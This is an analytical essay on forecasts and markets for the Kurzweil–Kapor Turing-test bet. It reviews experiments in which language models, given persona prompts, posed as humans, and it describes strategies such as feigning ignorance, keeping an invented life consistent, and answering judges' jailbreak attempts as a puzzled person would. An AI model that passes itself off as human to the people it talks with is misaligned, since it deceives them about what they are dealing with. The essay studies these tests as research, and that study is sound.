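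The model car requirement probably delays the question's resolution. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 analysis, compared the models of the time with the strong AGI criteria. GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on the exam questions, close to the required average of 90%. GPT-4 had solved only 22% of the programming problems, but the author expected OpenAI's newer o3 model to exceed 50%, based on its score on another programming benchmark. Because coding was improving quickly and robotics was not, the author thought robotics was likely to be the limiting factor. If so, an AI may meet the Turing test criterion long before the question resolves, and the true chance may be far above the minimum.

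Another Metaculus forecast supports this reading. In October 2025, 332 forecasters gave a median of 32.8 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Added to the weak AGI median, this gives July 2030, three years before the strong AGI median at the time. Medians don't add exactly, and the long tail of late forecasts would make the true sum later. Still, it is odd to expect superintelligence before general AI unless the strong AGI date depends on something else, such as the model car or a formal demonstration. In Metaculus's later figures, the interval is 28.1 months and the sum is January 2030, only ten months before the strong AGI median.

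The weak AGI question has no robotics criterion, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers the Turing test the hardest part of the question, so the forecast may be closer to the true chance of an AI passing that test. The forecast's most recent upper quartile is 1 November 2029, which implies at least a 75% chance that an AI will have met the Loebner-type criterion by then.

These minimums don't apply to the bet question. A Loebner-type test has short rounds, and a machine that passes after 25 minutes of questioning may fail after two hours. The strong AGI question's test is closer in length to the bet's and allows images and audio, which should make it harder than a text conversation. But it sets no pass threshold, so its administrators could accept a result that would fail under the Long Bet's rules. The minimums also don't apply to the date question, which has expert judges and foils.

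The strong AGI question can resolve without a Turing test, unlike the bet and date questions, so its forecast is mainly about whether people will accept that an AI could pass.

### Manifold's lower prices

Manifold traders have been far less confident about the bet. Manifold's main market on whether an AI would pass the Long Bet's test by the end of 2029 was at 58% in early April 2025, and its market on whether Kurzweil would win was at 60% in July. At another point in 2025, the page for another market, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, listed two markets on the bet at 52% and 55%.

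The resolution criteria make this gap harder to explain. A concession by Kapor would count as a win for Kurzweil in Manifold's market on the winner, but probably not as a Yes on Metaculus. Manifold's probability should therefore be higher, if anything.

Part of the gap may come from the long wait for a payout. A trader who agreed with Metaculus and bought at 60% in July 2025 would expect a return of 42% by January 2030, or about 8% a year, in play money. Many traders would prefer markets that pay out in weeks. The wait would also discourage traders who thought the price too high, so it would explain why the gap persists but not why Manifold is lower.

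The prices are also hard to reconcile. One market gave a 56% chance that the price of a Long Bet market would exceed 80% by the end of 2026. If that price was 52% at the time and traders had no reason to expect it to drift, it would have to average about 16% in the cases where it never passed 80%. That would mean traders expected news that would nearly settle the question three years before the deadline. More likely, traders had not brought the two prices into line.

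The expected date in the *AGI When?* market was 2031 in April 2025, 2038 on Manifold in March 2026 and 2046 in May. This date is a mean, and the market's last option covers 2049 and all later years, so a few percentage points of probability on that option move the mean a lot. At one stage the expected date was 2031 even though traders gave 62% to the years 2025 to 2029. A mean of 2046 still requires most of the probability to be on very late years. If the rest averaged 2030, about 84% would have to be on 2049 or later. Individual forecasters were moving to earlier AGI dates that spring, so the change to 2046 probably reflects doubts about whether the market would ever resolve, or a few large trades. In an older comment on Manifold, a trader complained that a single player could swing the expected date.

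### Will anyone hold a valid test?

One of the traders who doubted that *AGI When?* would resolve had sold their entire position by March 2026. This trader argued that someone would have to bother to hold the test and someone would have to build a "deeply misaligned" frontier model. Developers train their models not to pass for human, so the trader expected a delay of years until less scrupulous developers caught up. Another trader had already objected that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect, because it would be consistently truthful or avoid vulgarity, and that building one that could pass might be foolish and dangerous.

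An AI may be able to imitate a person and still decline to, so the reply that an AGI can pass a Turing test by definition misses the point. A better reply is that posing as a person may not take special training. In April 2025 a trader pointed to an experiment in which researchers only prompted GPT-4.5 to act like a person, and judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Other traders objected that the conversations lasted five minutes and that the judges were not very sharp. A model might not keep up the pose for two hours under hostile questioning, but the experiment weakens the claim that no available model will try. The Long Bet also lets whoever calls a session choose the computer, so the entrant could be a model that an outsider has adapted to pose as a person.

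A trader who asked when the tests would take place was told that nobody had planned any. Another replied that Long Bets seemed committed to at least one test in 2029. The rules do provide for a final session that year, so the bet question carries less risk than the date question that no test will take place. But someone still has to pay for the session, and the parties have to form a committee and find judges, foils and a machine worth testing.

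A concession could make the session unnecessary. One trader recalled an argument that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory because the AI was too clever to pass for human. The trader rejected this because Kapor had always argued that exact imitation is difficult, and because Turing also knew that the test requires more than intelligence. If Kapor agrees, he has little reason to concede merely because AI has become very capable.

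An 85% forecast leaves little room for all these risks. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a session takes place before 2030 and a 95% chance that someone enters a machine that will pose as a person. The machine would then need a 94% chance of passing for the overall probability to reach 85%. If the first two chances were 90% each, the overall probability would be only 81% even if the machine were certain to pass.

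No machine is certain to pass, because the ranking involves luck. In a session of three independent trials, a perfect impersonator would meet the rank condition at least once 92% of the time, but at least twice only 59% of the time. To justify a forecast of 85%, forecasters would have to assume that one successful trial is enough, that Kurzweil will get several sessions, or that the machine will seem more human than the foils. A simpler explanation is that many of them were forecasting whether AI would be good enough by 2029 and gave little thought to the session.

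Forecasters on the Loebner silver medal question appear to have done the same. The earliest date they could choose was October 2021, two years after the final contest. The five forecasters' median was still July 2031, according to Metaculus, and they gave only a 0.5% probability to a date after 2100.

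## What the Turing tests run so far show

Several experimenters have reported that a machine passed a Turing test, and after one such report in 2014, people around the world sent Kurzweil messages congratulating him on winning the bet. That report came from a University of Reading contest in which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. It convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The organisers counted anything above 30% as a pass, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014).

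That pass mark matches Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, Shieber (2014) objected that the forecast is much easier to meet than the test itself, in which judges should do no better than chance. He thought ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions, had arguably met the forecast decades early. A colleague who had served as a judge also told him that the five minutes covered two chats at once and that the system responded slowly, so a judge might get only four or five rounds with each candidate.

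Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, called the congratulations premature. He argued that posing as a child who speaks English as a second language restricts the conversation, and that five minutes is short enough to fool naive judges. When he tried the chatbot himself, it repeated sentences word for word. He asked how many marbles were in a bowl after he added two to two, and it replied that it had forgotten. In an earlier book he had predicted a period of premature claims that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk. He expected machines to be able to pass the test long before people broadly agreed that one had.

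Goostman would probably have failed the Long Bet's test even with judges this easy to fool. If each of three judges has a one-in-three chance of calling the machine human, at least two will do so in only 26% of trials.

### Games of five and fifteen minutes

Language models have done much better. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the judge and four as the person being compared with the machine. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would be picked as the person in half of its games.

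Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new players from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 | Yes | | | 59% |
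| LLaMA-3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMA-3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games with a persona prompt and 36% without one. The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without a persona also had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and details of the experiment, so they were allowed to lie but did it badly without more guidance.

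Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so their result is a poor guide to how human an ordinary chatbot seems. This selection isn't a problem under the Long Bet's rules, since anyone entering a machine would also look for the best prompt. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

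Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write its own prompt. It proposed the persona of a young Finnish adult who writes briefly, sometimes forgets details and changes position slightly during the conversation. Judges could not reliably tell the model from a person when it used that prompt with an added instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

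### What more time does

The fairest comparison between five-minute and fifteen-minute games uses LLaMA-3.1's results on Prolific, because the model and the type of prompt stayed the same. It won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the fifteen-minute games. Chance could explain a drop of that size, but judges in the five-minute study also did better against LLaMA-3.1 in games that ran longer. More time probably helps judges somewhat, but in the fifteen-minute games they still correctly identified GPT-5 only 41% of the time and LLaMA-3.1 only 44% of the time.

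Judges in an experiment with no time limit did far better, making one wrong identification in 37 games, although the organisers had excluded experts. But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which is much older than GPT-5. Jones and Bergen mention that judges in earlier three-party tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time, so the model's age may explain most of the difference.

The Finnish experiment, run in May 2026, used a recent model and longer games, 36 in all, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 games (47%), wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the judges to win, because models have seen less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They counted the result as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is lenient for a small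 experiment, since 33 definite verdicts are consistent with judges being right anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds of the time.

The games also involved less questioning than their length suggests. Each participant judged one pair of candidates while answering another judge's questions, and the median judge asked five questions. In the fifteen-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about eleven from each side. At that pace, a two-hour interview would allow nearly 90 questions, and the Long Bet's rules don't require the judge to split the two hours between two candidates.

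A long interview mainly lets the judge compare answers, but few judges in Finland tried to. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 judgments by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. Only nine relied on consistency with earlier answers, and those were no more accurate than chance. Nine cases are weak evidence of what a judge could do after an hour of careful notes.

In October 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a much larger set of experiments by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. Most of these tests were easier for the machine than a real interview. In the conversation task, for instance, judges read finished exchanges and could not ask anything. They recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, according to the 2025 preprint, *Can Machines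 Imitate Humans?*

The preprint also reports live games with one judge, one person and one machine. Judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. The researchers attributed this partly to refusals in which it announced that it was an AI, and to its ease with technical jargon. They then switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled and ran 188 more games with 28 participants. In these conversations of up to eight exchanges, judges were no longer always right, but their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges. This is the most direct evidence that longer questioning helps judges, although it comes from very short conversations and an old model.

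### Which questions work

Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. But they were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction meant to make a model abandon its role. These tactics were rare, and perhaps they looked effective only because better judges were more likely to think of them. A developer preparing a machine for the bet could also train it to respond to them as a puzzled person would.

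Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine. This counts against Kapor's view that a judge could do so by asking about things the machine had never experienced. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily describe being in love or feeling the wind because their training data contains so much writing about such experiences.

His argument has more support when the judges are specialists. Segersven and Henttonen recount an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The Long Bet's committee could appoint judges with that kind of knowledge, but this would help only if the human foils had it too. Otherwise the foils would do no better than the machine. Even with such foils, the machine could claim never to have climbed.

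A shared background may help judges tell people from machines. The San Diego students were more accurate than the Prolific players, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. The Long Bet's judges should not know the foils, but the committee could still choose judges and foils from the same city or profession.

The cues judges rely on can also mislead them. In Finland, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice. The model could write casual Finnish, which the judges did not expect. Judgments based on what language models can and cannot do were more often right than wrong, though there were only 24 of them.

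### Would experts do better?

An expert judge should at least avoid mistakes like the one about colloquial Finnish, but the direct evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither frequent chatbot users nor people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate than other participants. These were ordinary participants reporting their own knowledge and chatbot use, so the results may not show what real experts can do.

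Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for their language tasks. The experts recognised machine responses more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. They too judged finished text, and their advantage might be larger if they could choose their own questions. Practice seems to matter less. When the researchers told ordinary judges after each trial whether they were right, accuracy in later trials improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

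A better judge may still find plenty of signs that a text is machine-written. In the same study, a simple statistical classifier recognised 83% of machine-written image captions, while human judges recognised 46%. The classifier was trained on many examples, and it did worse on conversations from models outside its training data. Even so, machine text can evidently differ from human text in regular ways that people overlook. Kapor needs judges who can spot these differences unaided, since the ban on machine enhancement in *A Wager on the Turing Test* presumably rules out using a classifier.

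### Why knowing more can hurt

Judges in Jones and Bergen's games were unusually accurate when they cited a candidate's ignorance as the reason for their verdict. One judge chose a candidate as the human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass, a language model therefore has to pretend not to know things that most people don't know, and stronger models know more of these things.

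A model can feign ignorance for five minutes with little more than an occasional "no idea". Two hours would be harder, because the judge can look for a pattern in what the model claims not to know. People's gaps in knowledge are usually consistent with what they do know. Someone who can solve a differential equation will know what a fraction is, and a nurse will know more about bandages than about contract law. A model has to choose gaps that fit the life it has invented, remember them, and avoid using the missing knowledge an hour later. A more capable model may also be better at this, so knowing more need not make it a worse imitator overall.

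General ability has so far been a poor predictor of success in Turing tests. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, partly because some judges thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose image captions seemed about equally human could differ in their scores for caption quality. GIT scored higher than BLIP for quality, but BLIP was better at imitating humans. A model's results on mathematics or programming benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of its chances in the bet.

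The human foils in the date question are all experts on AI, so a machine posing as a slang-using teenager with no technical knowledge would stand out at once. It would have to pose as an AI expert instead, which would let it show more of its knowledge. But it would also have to discuss the weaknesses of language models with people who are looking for them.

### How close the experiments come

None of these experiments meets the conditions of the Long Bet or the date question. All the live games also used one human foil at a time, whereas the Long Bet uses three.

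| Test | Time | Judges | Foils | Result or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goostman, 2014 | 5 minutes for two chats | 30, no known expertise | One at a time | Fooled 33% of judges |
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | 5 minutes for two chats | Students and Prolific users | One | GPT-4.5 won 73% with a persona |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes for two chats | Prolific users | One | GPT-5 won 59% |
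| Segersven and Henttonen | 30–100 minutes, about five questions | Volunteers from a university database | One | 17 verdicts right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Long Bet | Two hours per candidate | No set standard | Three | Two of three judges fooled, plus the rank condition |
| Date question | At least two consecutive hours | AI experts | Five in Barnett's example | Half of the judges rank the AI above a fifth of the foils |

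Conversation length is the main obstacle to treating these results as evidence about the Long Bet, which has no expertise requirement. If the bet's judges called GPT-5 human as often as the players did after fifteen minutes, it would fool at least two of the three judges in about 63% of trials, but it would still have to meet the rank condition. The calculation also treats a forced choice between two candidates as a verdict on one of them, while a Long Bet judge may call all four candidates human.

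With judges like these, the threshold in the date question adds little difficulty. Suppose each judge ranked a machine and five equally convincing foils, and we predicted the rankings from the two-candidate games using the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. GPT-4.5 without a persona won only 36% of its games, but it would finish above at least one foil in 67% of the rankings. ELIZA would do so in just under half, almost enough to pass. Nearly all the difficulty of Barnett's test must therefore come from the two hours and the experts, and the experiments with recent models provide little evidence about either.

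Kurzweil's objections to Goostman apply less strongly to the newer results. Judges compared the machine with a real person, which limits how much a persona can excuse, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times in four. Its persona of an introverted teenager did excuse short, casual answers, much as Goostman's persona of a Ukrainian child excused bad English, but the Long Bet also lets candidates invent a life. Kurzweil's complaint about time still applies, because fifteen minutes split between two candidates gives each about a sixteenth of the time in a two-hour interview.

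The experiments cannot settle the bet by themselves, because the bet's committee did not appoint the judges or conduct the interviews. Barnett's question about the bet was still open in October 2025, months after Jones and Bergen first reported the GPT-4.5 result. Kurzweil and Kapor could agree to settle the bet on such evidence, but Kapor would have to accept a much shorter test than the one he negotiated.
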